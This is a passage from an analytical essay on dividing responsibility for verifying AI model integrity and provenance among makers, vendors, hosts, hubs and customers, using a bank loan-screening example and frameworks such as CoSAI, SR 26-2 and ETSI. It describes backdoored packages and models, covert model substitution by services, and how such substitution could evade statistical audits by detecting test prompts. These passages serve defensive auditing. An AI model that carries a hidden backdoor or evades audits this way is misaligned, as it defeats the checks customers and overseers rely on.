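A model is only one part of an AI product, and small application providers cannot inspect all the other parts. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference system from 48 open-source projects to show how much software may be involved. They used a language model to suggest candidates for each function, from collecting data to serving answers, and kept only projects with documented use in production.

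The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which are outside packages they need to work. Those packages need others, which brings the total to 11,508. Together, the projects and packages contain about 392 million lines of code, of which 309 million are in the packages. Someone reading a thousand lines an hour would need nearly 200 working years to read it all. The full total would be higher, because the count excludes the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++.

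A fault in the software around a model can compromise an application even if the model has passed careful checks. In early 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency to publish a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to models. The release stole cloud credentials and access keys, and verifying every model file would not have prevented the theft.

But the reference system is much larger than what the bank's vendor needs. It includes software for collecting data and training models from scratch, while the vendor only fine-tunes and runs one model. Much of the total is also ordinary software, and developers already have tools to lock its versions and check it for known flaws. The number of models is far smaller. Yasmin and colleagues found 1,059 uses of models across their 401 projects, an average of fewer than three per project, which even a small firm can vet.

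Automated rules can reduce the remaining work. An application provider could have its systems refuse any model without a fixed revision, any file format that runs code, and any model on a public list of unsafe ones. The last rule alone would catch the models that Nguyen and colleagues traced. Rules that rely on signatures can still let malicious code through. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the LiteLLM attackers worked through the project's legitimate build system, which can attach valid signatures to such code. Firms that had fixed their version at an earlier release would have avoided the malicious one only until they updated.

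A small firm could save even more effort by choosing from a trusted catalogue of models vetted by a cloud host, a hub or a large software company. The catalogue's operator then does much of the verification, and the application provider has to trust that work. A signature from the catalogue may prove only that the operator supplied the files, as with NVIDIA's copy of Llama. The catalogue may also lack the compressed copy that the application provider wants.

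The objection from scale therefore rules out requiring application providers to inspect every component themselves, but it doesn't rule out a narrower duty. The bank's vendor can buy a scanning service and take the original model from a catalogue, but it still has to decide whether the model suits loan screening, test it on loan applications, and keep a record that lets it warn the bank if something goes wrong. No scanning service or catalogue operator has the loan files or customer list that these tasks require.

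## The case for placing the duty on customers, and what they can see

The bank's vendor can measure how often its product sorts old loan applications correctly, but only the bank knows how it uses the results. If staff use them to decide which applications to read first, a faulty model wastes some of their time. If the bank automatically refuses everyone in the bottom group, the same fault leads it to reject people it should have lent to. How carefully anyone should verify the model depends on this use, which the vendor may never learn about.

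The customer also answers for the result. A rejected applicant complains to the bank, and the bank's supervisor examines the bank, not the firm that trained the model. The customer can refuse to buy, while the other parties gain from a sale and so have less reason to stop one over a missing signature or an unnamed dataset. If enough customers turned down products without such records, vendors would have to start keeping them. On this view, the customer doesn't need to inspect any files, only to ask for the evidence and refuse to buy if it is poor.

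### Banks and the models they buy

US bank supervisors have long held banks responsible for models they buy. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risk that a bank relies on a bad model or misuses a good one. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has since replaced it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the replacement on 17 April 2026.

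The new guidance keeps the principle. The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods that a bank would have for its own model, but write that "the principles of model risk management remain applicable". They consider it sound practice for a bank to have its own staff or outside experts validate the vendor's product, to learn about the product's design and development data, and to compare its outputs with actual outcomes. A lender can make this comparison only in part, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The agencies also support the argument from stakes, noting that similar models can present different risks at two banks and that a sound model becomes risky when a bank misapplies it.

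SR 26-2 puts limited pressure on banks. Ignoring it will not by itself bring supervisory criticism, although unsafe practices and breaches of the law still can. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, lists "streamlined expectations" for validating vendor models among the main changes. IBM compared the two texts and found that vendor models are fully subject to risk management under both, but that the texts differ in depth.

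The agencies also exclude generative AI and agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks with little supervision) from the guidance. The loan-screening product may therefore fall outside it. The vendor built the product on a model that generates text, but the product only sorts applications into three groups, and the agencies do not define generative AI precisely enough to settle whether it counts. They leave each bank to choose controls for excluded tools in line with its existing practices. The OCC said in April that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. For now, a bank is still responsible for the AI it buys but has little official advice on how to check it.

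### What a customer can demand

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) is more practical. The directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote it for any organisation that develops or deploys AI, including one that outsources the whole system. It pairs each risk with a question, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" The directorate also advises organisations to discuss security with vendors early and write the requirements into contracts. For the bank, this advice suggests five demands, though the directorate does not spell out all of them.

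- Contract terms that divide the work. The contract would state which party performs each security task, what the vendor may do with the bank's data, and how the service would continue if a supplier failed.
- A named model and version. The vendor would identify the original model, its publisher, the exact revision and everyone who changed the weights afterward. A promise to use "the latest model" gives the bank nothing to check later.
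- Notice of changes. The vendor would warn the bank before replacing the model or rewriting its instructions, and keep the old version running while the bank repeated its tests. The directorate also tells organisations to ask about AI features that suppliers add to existing products, since a customer can acquire a model without ever deciding to buy one.
- An evidence pack, containing signatures, a bill of materials and test results. CoSAI's framework has a fuller list.
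- A right to audit. The bank, or a firm it hires, could inspect the vendor's records and compute the hash of the file on the vendor's servers.

An audit is the only one of the five that gives the bank more than the vendor's own account, but it works only if the vendor has the files. If the vendor rents its model from a cloud host, the vendor would have to get audit rights from the host and pass them on to the bank, and a small vendor may be unable to do that.

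### Testing a model from the outside

The main objection to making customers responsible is that a customer who reaches a model through a service never holds the model file. Even a flawless evidence pack may describe a different model from the one answering the customer's requests. Whoever runs the server also has a motive to substitute another model, because a smaller or more heavily compressed one costs less to run.

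Customers can see the answers a service returns. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one answer proves little, but many answers to the same prompts form a pattern that differs from model to model. Researchers have developed tests that compare the service's pattern with that of a trusted copy of the model it is supposed to run.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a design that later studies have used or tried to improve on. The auditor takes 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asks both the service and the trusted copy to continue them, about ten times per fragment. Each continuation is at most 50 tokens long, a token being a word or piece of a word. Two continuations of the same fragment get a score equal to the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the service and the reference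 is then:

distance = (average score within the reference) + (average score within the service) − 2 × (average score between the two)

If the service and the reference run the same model, an answer from one resembles an answer from the other about as closely as two reference answers resemble each other, and the distance between the two sets of answers is close to zero. To check whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the auditor can randomly divide all the answers into two new groups, recompute the distance and repeat this many times. If the original distance is greater than nearly all the recomputed ones, that is evidence that the service differs from the reference.

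In simulations, the test detected compressed models and models with watermarks (hidden statistical marks in their output) with a median success rate of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time when the model had been trained on just one pass through 1,000 examples. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test. Its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 did.

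Those results describe services from more than two years ago, and a failed test does not prove deceit. A company might have compressed the model without saying so, or set it up incorrectly. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any changes that would alter the output. One of them, Together AI, passed every test; Liang co-founded it, as the paper discloses. The researchers did not share their results with any of the companies before publication.

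The newest tests are cheaper. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) study relays, companies that resell access to many models. Their test asks a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models asked for a random number pick some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The auditor asks the relay five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 answers per question from a trusted source, usually the model maker's own service. The auditor runs a standard statistical test on each question, then combines the five results so that one revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones. This is necessary because a substitute may give the same answers most often as the real model on some questions.

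Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 recent models, substituting each one for each of the others, for a total of 240 substitutions. On average, the evidence clearly separated every substitution from honest service. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to other parts of a service. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools an AI agent chooses, and *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) addresses whether a service provides as much reasoning effort as the customer paid for.

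Model substitution does seem to happen, at least among disreputable sellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested eight models through each of three resellers and compared the answers with a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 services did not match the model they advertised. On questions from a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

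Two services sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points lower on a hard mathematics test, a much smaller drop than a swap to so small a model should cause. The comparison may therefore have correctly detected a problem but misidentified the substitute. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers, and a bank would be unlikely to buy from one of them. The resellers' failure rate can't be assumed to apply to established cloud hosts.

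### What the tests miss

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked at how a dishonest service could escape detection. The simplest way is to compress the model only moderately. They trained programs to tell a model's answers from those of a compressed copy, and the programs did no better than chance. Benchmarks were little help either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge and a compressed version scored 77.8%.

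Equality testing also did poorly. Cai and colleagues found that, on smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time, and often at about the 5% rate expected from false alarms alone. Gao and colleagues had reported good results for similar compression on similar prompts. The later paper doesn't explain the difference, so a customer should not rely on the 77.4% figure.

A service can also substitute another model for only some answers. Equality testing did no better than chance when one answer in five came from the compressed copy, even with larger models. Miao and colleagues have estimated the proportion of substituted answers, but only in simulations with a constant substitution rate. A more sophisticated service would recognise test questions and send them to the real model, and it could easily spot an auditor who asks for a random colour 50 times.

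Zhang and colleagues measured error rates by setting up six services whose models they knew. Equality testing accepted 19% of the substitutes as genuine and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest services. Their other method, matching answers against a library of known models, missed 5% of the substitutes and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest services.

False alarms are a bigger problem for customers who buy finished applications. Miao and colleagues kept each model the same and changed only its instructions and settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed up to 31% of audits after changes as small as a neutral one-line instruction or a lower limit on answer length. DeepSeek's model failed almost every time when told to answer directly or in lowercase. Application providers routinely add their own instructions, and often documents for the model to consult, so a product that uses the model it advertises could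 easily fail a comparison with that model on its own.

All these comparisons also require a trusted reference. For a closed model, the reference is the maker's own service, so the test can't detect a change the maker has made to the model there. For the bank's product, which the vendor fine-tuned, no reference exists outside the vendor. *DiFR* (2025) explains that these tests check whether a collection of outputs is statistically consistent with a reference. They can't establish which model produced a particular answer, so a rejected applicant who wants to know which model assessed her application needs the vendor's logs.

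Some services reveal the probability that the model assigned to each token, and Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence that software alone can provide. To check these probabilities, the auditor must run a copy of the model, which is impossible if the model is closed. Differences in hardware and software also change the probabilities slightly, even when the provider is running the model it claims to run. Many services, including Amazon Bedrock and Anthropic as of March 2025, do not reveal these probabilities.

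Special hardware offers a stronger check. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which can issue a signed statement of the software and weights loaded into it. In a trial with one small model, Cai and colleagues found that using one reduced output by about 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once, and by 15% when it handled one. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the server's operator, and needs a published hash of the genuine model to compare with the statement. Most importantly, the operator has to install the system, so the customer can only ask for this evidence.

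### Silent changes

A service can change after purchase, as GPT-4 did when its accuracy on prime numbers fell. Cesarano and Monperrus note that ordinary monitoring can miss such a change because it tracks speed and error messages, which can look normal while the answers get worse.

Outside tests are most useful to a customer here because, as Gao and colleagues note, the customer can compare the service with itself at an earlier date. The bank would need neither the weights nor the vendor's help. On the day it accepts the product, it could run a few hundred invented loan applications several times each and store the results, then repeat the tests every week and compare. Most of the applications should be borderline, since a small change in the model would move those from one group to another. They would also look like ordinary business, which makes them harder for a dishonest operator to recognise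 as tests. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise suggests testing live models periodically against expected or historical results.

A difference would show that something had changed, but not what. The vendor might have replaced the model or edited its instructions, or the host might have updated its software. If the contract requires the vendor to give notice of changes, the bank can treat an unexplained difference as a possible breach and demand an explanation. A serious limitation is that the method can't detect whether the vendor supplied the wrong model from the start, because the bank would be using that model as its standard for comparison.

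### A coding tool with an unnamed base model

Cursor, a tool for writing software, launched its own model, Composer 2, on 19 March 2026. It cost much less than rival models, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026). The launch did not mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer soon found evidence of this. Cursor confirmed it after users noticed references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model had gone into the base.

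Cursor had permission to use Moonshot's model. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduced a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised partnership through Fireworks AI, a model host. No one has suggested that anybody tampered with the model's files. But customers lacked information about the model's provenance, which would matter a good deal to some of them, because an organisation whose rules exclude Chinese models could have adopted one without knowing.

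Equality testing would not have exposed the connection between Cursor's model and Kimi K2.5. Cursor had trained the model much further, so a comparison would probably have shown a difference, as it would for an unrelated model. Users found out because the name leaked, and a more careful vendor might have prevented that. Customers would have done better to ask Cursor which model it had started from and to require a truthful answer in the contract.

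Cursor has since become more open. It described its training methods in a paper, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built the successor, Composer 2.5, on Kimi's weights too. In November 2026, a House report found that Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash were running Chinese models (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). Two committees issued the report after a months-long investigation (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out such models because of geopolitical risk.

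### Large buyers and small ones

Supporters of a customer's duty can reply that buyers don't need to see the model themselves if they can bind those who do by contract. A large bank making a purchase worth millions can require the vendor to disclose the base model and allow audits, but a credit union with forty staff will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms or go without. The supervisors' $30 billion threshold reflects risk and complexity, not bargaining power, but it also means that the buyers with the least leverage have the least official guidance to cite when they ask for better terms.

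Small buyers may still benefit from what large ones obtain. Once a vendor has prepared a bill of materials for one bank, it can send the same document to every customer at almost no cost. Anyone who runs a five-cent test of a public service can publish the results. But audits take up the vendor's time for each customer, and keeping an old version running for one customer costs money, so a vendor has reason to reserve both for its biggest accounts. It may also disclose its base model only in confidence, in which case the other customers learn nothing.

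Even a large bank can obtain only what its vendor knows or can get from suppliers. If the vendor rents the model from a host that won't reveal a hash of it, the bank can refuse to buy, but it can't get the hash through its contract with the vendor. It is fair to expect every customer to decide how much depends on the product, ask what is inside it and keep a record of its answers to compare with later ones. But if customers had to prove the model's integrity or origin, most would need evidence that only companies further upstream can supply.

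## The case for dividing the duty by control

The maker of a model, the vendor that builds on it and the customer that buys the product each control some of the steps between training and use. Each party could be responsible for verifying the steps it controls. Cloud companies have long split security work with their customers this way, and Microsoft and CoSAI have adapted the method to AI.

### From cloud computing to AI

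Under the shared responsibility model for cloud computing, the provider and the customer each secure what they control, which depends on the type of service. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents bare machines and installs everything on them, so it also has to install the security updates. With platform as a service (PaaS), the customer rents machines on which the provider already runs the operating system and development tools. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer rents a finished application, such as webmail, and leaves the updates to the provider but looks after its own passwords.

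Microsoft applies this to AI by dividing a system into three layers. The platform layer runs the model and protects its weights, the application layer is the product built around the model, and the usage layer covers how people use the product. Security duties "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks". A customer therefore has the fewest duties when it buys a finished assistant such as Copilot, and the most when it builds its own model. Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products because they require the least expertise. This is sound advice for a small firm, but Microsoft sells such products and has a commercial interest in recommending them.

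The three layers work less well for verifying a model's origin. Microsoft puts the weights in the same layer as the machines that run them, so there is no separate layer for a company that publishes a model for others to run. The safeguards Microsoft describes for that layer mostly filter harmful prompts and answers, and it doesn't mention signatures or provenance.

### CoSAI's layers, roles and operating models

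CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) adds a layer for the model's maker and another for data. CoSAI's governing board approved it on 26 May. In announcing the framework, CoSAI (2026) described the model supply chain as a blind spot in earlier schemes. The named contributors are Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, all of which supply AI products, software or chips.

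CoSAI wants to stop the arguments that follow a failure, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer and the application team blames the model. It proposes that "there should be exactly one accountable party per activity to prevent overlaps." That party answers for the activity even if others carry it out.

CoSAI illustrates the rule with a chatbot that an attacker tricks into revealing personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's weakness to such tricks and for documenting that weakness. The cloud provider is responsible for keeping its customers' systems separate, and the application developer for checking user input and limiting what the chatbot can access. The organisation that uses the chatbot is responsible for its decision about which data the chatbot could access.

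The framework's eight roles fit into its five layers as follows.

| Layer | What it covers | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Company rules, legal compliance, staff use | AI system users; AI system governance |
| Information | Data and who may use it | Data provider |
| Application | The product built on the model | Application developer; agentic platform provider |
| Platform | The software and machines that run the model | Model serving; AI platform provider; agentic platform provider |
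| Model provider | Training and supplying the model | Model provider |

Each party's share of responsibility for a layer depends on which of four operating models the customer has chosen. Three are the AI versions of SaaS, PaaS and IaaS. In the fourth, an agentic platform provider supplies the software for building agents.

### Who verifies the model

CoSAI expects model providers to sign their models, track each dataset from raw data to finished model, keep versions with a record of changes, and disclose vulnerabilities. Those who argue for provider responsibility would give providers much the same duties.

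More unusually, CoSAI gives a duty to whoever serves the model, meaning the party that runs the software through which it answers requests. That party must ensure the integrity of models "at load-time and during runtime" and stop compromised files from running. CoSAI separates this role from training the model and from owning the machines. The assignment makes sense because this party is the last to handle the files before anyone uses them, and someone could alter a file after the download, when an earlier signature check would no longer help.

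The customer's share of the model layer grows as it takes on more of the system.

| | Finished application (AI-SaaS) | Managed platform (AI-PaaS) | Agent platform (Agent-PaaS) | Self-hosting (IaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's share | None | Evaluating the model | Shared with the provider | Full ownership |
| Provider's share | Manages the layer | Manages the layer | Manages the layer | Manages the layer |

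"Customer" here means whoever rents the service. A vendor that builds its product on a cloud host's models is a customer in the second column, even though it is a provider to the bank that buys the product.

### Where the framework breaks its own rule

Under self-hosting, CoSAI labels the model layer both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". It defines "customer-owned" to mean that the customer is fully accountable and the provider supplies no default controls. It defines "provider-managed" to mean that the provider owns and operates the layer and the customer inherits its controls. The same layer cannot fit both definitions, yet CoSAI gives all five layers this pair of labels in the self-hosting column.

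A more detailed table in the appendix suggests what CoSAI may have meant. It makes a self-hosting customer responsible for the model's procurement, licensing, deployment and safety, and lists the provider's share as "Varies by model source". On a generous reading, the maker is responsible for everything up to release and the customer for everything after it.

That reading is consistent with one accountable party per activity, but CoSAI also states the rule as one accountable party per component. Only the activity version can work for verification, because a model is one component, while signing it and checking the signature are two activities that different parties have to perform.

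Even then, CoSAI doesn't apply the rule consistently. Its detailed tables assign tasks such as content filtering and fine-tuning to an accountable party, but none has a row for checking a model's signature or hash. They also have no column for the party that serves the model. That party's duty to check files at loading appears only in the description of its role, so a company that worked from the tables alone would miss it.

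The evidence requirements have a similar gap. For the model layer, CoSAI lists model cards, training data documentation, adversarial testing reports, and SLSA attestations about how the provider built the model. Its example of minimum evidence from a model provider keeps the first three and adds bias evaluations and a software bill of materials, but omits the attestations. Neither list includes signatures, though CoSAI expects providers to supply them. For a cloud provider, the minimum is an auditor's report on its security controls, a summary of its penetration tests, and its terms for handling incidents. None of these would show a customer that the cloud provider had checked the model's files when loading them.

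CoSAI presents its short list of minimum requirements as an example and publishes fuller requirements in a separate workbook, so a careful buyer can ask for more. But purchasing teams tend to copy short lists, and a team that copied this one could buy an AI product without requesting cryptographic proof of where its model came from.

CoSAI also leaves the consequences of failure to law, contracts and company policy. It advises organisations to settle remedies in their contracts at each boundary between layers. This is reasonable for a voluntary framework, which cannot punish anyone. But the advice is little help with open-weight models, because a vendor that downloads one from a hub rarely has a negotiated contract in which to settle remedies.

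### The bank's product under the framework

If the bank's vendor downloads the compressed model, fine-tunes it and runs the product on its own servers, the vendor is responsible for almost all the verification. Under the table, it is both the provider of a finished application to the bank and a self-hosting customer of the firms upstream. The first role leaves the bank with no responsibility for the model layer, and the second makes the vendor responsible for all of it. Because the vendor also serves the model, it must check the files when it loads them.

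The third party that compressed the model may not count as a model provider. If it doesn't, none of the eight roles clearly fits, and nobody has a duty to give the vendor a signature for the compressed file it downloaded.

Fine-tuning causes a worse problem. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for it and the application developer responsible for doing it. That could suit a service in which the model provider runs the fine-tuning for its customers. In the bank example, however, the model's maker would be accountable for training it doesn't know about, on loan files it will never see. The sensible solution is to treat the vendor as the model provider for the fine-tuned version. CoSAI's definitions tend to support this, since they describe application developers as doing at most "light customization", such as writing prompts, and model providers as those who train and tune models.

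If the product runs on the bank's own servers, the bank serves the model and has to check it at loading, which it can do by verifying the vendor's signature. But under the self-hosting column, the bank would also be responsible for procuring the model and for its safety, although the vendor chose and trained it. CoSAI wrote that column for organisations that pick their own models, and none of the four operating models covers a finished product installed on a customer's machines.

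The framework works better when the vendor calls an unmodified model through a cloud host. The model provider signs the files, the host checks them at loading, and the vendor evaluates whether the model can screen loans. Each task has one accountable party that is able to perform it. However, the vendor has no proof that the host did its part. It could ask the host for a signed statement of the hash of the files it loaded, but CoSAI's minimum doesn't include that step.

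The bank has no share of the model layer in this version either, but it still has responsibilities. CoSAI puts regulatory compliance in the business layer and says requirements "cascade" from there to the layers below. So the bank could require a named model and a verified signature, and the vendor would have to obtain them. CoSAI gives the example of a regional bank that must show examiners that someone with authority reviewed its credit model for bias and accepted the risk.

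The framework relies here on SR 11-7, which US supervisors had replaced more than five weeks before CoSAI approved the document. Because the replacement excludes generative AI, supervisors may expect less of such a bank than CoSAI assumes.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

Governments and standards bodies have also divided the work among roles. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, and 80% of respondents to a consultation on the plan supported it. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard.

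Both documents give most of the supply-chain work to developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who deploy one in their own infrastructure or do so for other organisations under contract. The main requirements are nearly identical in the two documents.

| Requirement | Developers | System operators |
|---|---|---|
| Follow secure supply-chain processes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess the risks of outside components | Yes | Yes |
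| Release hashes for model components | Yes | |
| Record where public training data came from | Yes | |
| Justify in writing the use of a poorly documented or poorly secured model | | Yes |
| Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Yes | Yes |
| Tell users before updating a model | | Yes |

The definition of a developer solves the problem that CoSAI's roles create in the bank example. It includes anyone who adapts a model, so it covers the vendor that fine-tuned the model and very probably the third party that compressed it. That third party would therefore have to release hashes for its copy.

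The bank would also gain a written justification, which CoSAI doesn't offer, if the vendor used the compressed copy despite its sparse model card. The vendor would have to explain its choice, perhaps by showing that no other supplier had a suitable model, and share the explanation with end-users, including the bank's staff.

Several requirements apply to both developers and operators. When the two are separate companies, both must re-run evaluations on a model they intend to use. CoSAI's rule is supposed to prevent this kind of overlap.

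Under the two ETSI documents, developers must release hashes so that others can verify the files, but no provision expressly tells operators to verify them. The nearest one requires operators to have processes and tools to "track, authenticate, manage version control and secure" their assets. An auditor might read that as including a hash check when the operator does not. CoSAI, by contrast, assigns someone to check files when they are loaded but leaves signatures out of the evidence that buyers should collect. A company could reasonably combine ETSI's duty to publish with CoSAI's duty to check. It should also ask for a signature, which is harder to fake than a hash alone.

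Some firms may fit neither role. The UK government considers the code unlikely to cover organisations that offer or sell models without developing or deploying them, which would exclude pure resellers and perhaps some hubs. ETSI kept the role definitions but not the table of examples that contains this exclusion. Both texts also say that some of the developers' provisions are less applicable to open-source models, and refer readers to a separate guide. The developer of an open-source model might therefore dispute that it has to publish anything.

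### Principles for dividing the work

Lists of roles will always miss some cases, such as a firm that only compresses a model. Legal scholars have tried to state the principles behind the lists so that people can settle such cases by arguing from those principles. Teichmann (2026) proposes four principles in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*.

- Control. The more a party controls the design or operation of a system, the more it should do to prevent harm.
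- Foreseeability. A duty should go to the party that can reasonably anticipate the danger. A model's maker can anticipate general faults, and a hospital can anticipate that its doctors will rely on the model too much.
- Benefit. Those who profit should bear some of the cost, as in the rule that polluters pay. A bank that saves money through automated credit scoring should spend part of the savings on compliance.
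- Capability. A duty should go to a party with the skill, resources and access to perform it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The research, which Microsoft funded, concerns AI that acts without human approval. Teichmann writes about legal duties for general-purpose models. Neither work discusses in detail who should check a signature, but their principles are general enough to apply to that question.

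The two lists largely overlap. Both include control, and preventive capacity is much the same as capability. Knowledge is close to foreseeability, except that a party may fail to know something it ought to have foreseen. The main difference is that one list includes benefit and the other includes contribution. Someone who compresses a model and gives it away contributes to the risk without earning anything, while the bank earns money from a model it did nothing to create.

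Brown had earlier based a framework for UK regulators on transparency, incentivisation, efficacy and accountability. Transparency matters when one party controls a file and another knows what it should contain.

### When the principles point to different parties

Sometimes the conflict is easy to resolve. When a cloud host loads a model, the host has the control and the capability to verify it, but the maker knows the correct hash. The maker can send the hash to the host so that the host can check the model.

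Responsibility for training records is harder to assign when the model is free. Suppose a university group trained the model. Judged by knowledge and control, the duty belongs to the group, because nobody else saw the data. The vendor and the bank profit from the model and have more staff and money, but they cannot give a first-hand account of training they did not witness. Benefit is therefore a good guide to who should pay for verification, but not to who should do it. The group has to keep the records, and the firms that profit could fund the work or choose a better-documented model. Teichmann accepts that a small open-source developer should not carry the same burden as a large commercial laboratory.

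Suppose the third party planted a backdoor in the compressed copy. It contributed most to the risk and controlled the compression. But the vendor controlled the choice of file and could have foreseen the danger, since malicious models on hubs are well known. For unclear cases, Teichmann suggests asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and has the capability to deal with it. This test favours giving the check to the vendor, which can download the signed original and compress it again. Assigning the check by contribution to the risk would be a mistake, because nobody should rely on a possible attacker to look for its own backdoor, though contribution may be the right basis for blame afterward.

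The same objection applies, in a less extreme form, to dividing the duty by control, which tends to leave every party checking its own work. For example, a host that runs a cheaper model than it advertises also controls the loading step, so this rule makes it responsible for detecting its own substitution.

Large companies deal with this internally by separating the people who own a risk from those who check it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how providers following the EU's code for general-purpose AI assign four separate responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. CoSAI's rule could allow a similar separation between companies if it treated confirming a check as a separate activity and made someone other than the party that did the check accountable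 for it.

The drawback of dividing the duty by knowledge is that it can reward ignorance. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm that monitors its AI closely produces evidence regulators can use against it, while a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim not to have known. For example, a vendor that looks up a model's signature and finds none has a record of using an unsigned model, which it would not have if it had never looked. Foreseeability avoids this problem because it covers what the vendor should have found out.

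The principles can also fail to identify anyone well placed to act. Reed and colleagues argue that only developers know their models' limitations and only users know how the models will be used. A developer can document known biases in its training data, but it probably can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. The danger may arise only when choices that each seemed reasonable are combined.

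Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user, here the bank, primarily responsible, while also holding suppliers to account for the risks they shape. Teichmann's test instead points to the vendor in the backdoor example. The two answers are compatible because Teichmann's concerns who should have checked the file, while Reed and colleagues' concerns who answers to the regulator when the product fails. CoSAI's rule addresses only who should have checked the file. It assigns activities, but a wrongly refused loan may result from several activities that different companies each performed correctly.

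A bank that is responsible for the result needs a way to get information from its suppliers. Reed and colleagues point to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which requires firms to secure disclosure, cooperation and access for auditors from suppliers of outsourced IT. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial firms. The researchers doubt that contracts will work as well for AI, because suppliers want to protect confidential information and buyers may not know what to ask for.

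These doubts are weaker for integrity than for provenance. A request for a model's name, version, hash and signature is as easy to write as one for the full history of its training data. But a hash reveals almost nothing about how the model works, while the training history could help the maker's competitors or the people suing it.

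## The case for model hubs and independent auditors

When each party verifies only the steps it controls, it mostly checks its own work, whereas a model hub or an outside auditor can check work done by others.

A hub can see every upload. In the bank example, the third party that compressed the model has no contract with the vendor, but it does have an account on the hub. The hub can see everything else that account uploads and every later change to the file, while the vendor sees only the version it downloaded. One scan by the hub can also serve everyone who downloads the file. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that more than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, which holds over 3 million models. If each company did its own scanning, they would repeat the same work thousands of times, and the smaller ones would often do it badly. Finally, a hub can take a file down, while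 a maker whose name an impostor has used can only complain and a customer can only refuse to buy.

An auditor's advantage is access that customers don't have. An auditor bound to secrecy could read the training history that a model provider won't show its customers, and publish only a conclusion. It could also enter a cloud host's systems and compute the hash of the model running there.

### What Hugging Face checks

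According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site runs every file through ClamAV, a free antivirus program, each time an uploader saves a change. Cisco announced that it would scan every public file with an updated version of ClamAV. Two other security firms, JFrog and Protect AI, examine models in particular. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes JFrog's tool, whose results appear on the site. Hugging Face has a similar arrangement with Protect AI, whose scanner looks for harmful code in several common file formats. According to the summary in Plushcap's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, VirusTotal, a service that compares files with a large database of known malware, continuously scans more than 2.2 million of the site's public repositories, the folders in which uploaders keep models or datasets.

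If a scan finds a file unsafe, Hugging Face displays a warning and advises the owner to remove the file. A file with no label may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

It is also unclear how thoroughly the site scans large files. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German AI site, cites the hub's documentation as limiting scans to files under 2 GB, which conflicts with the promise to scan every file. A model with nine billion weights normally exceeds 2 GB even after compression, so if the limit applies, the antivirus scan skips many of the files that people most want to check.

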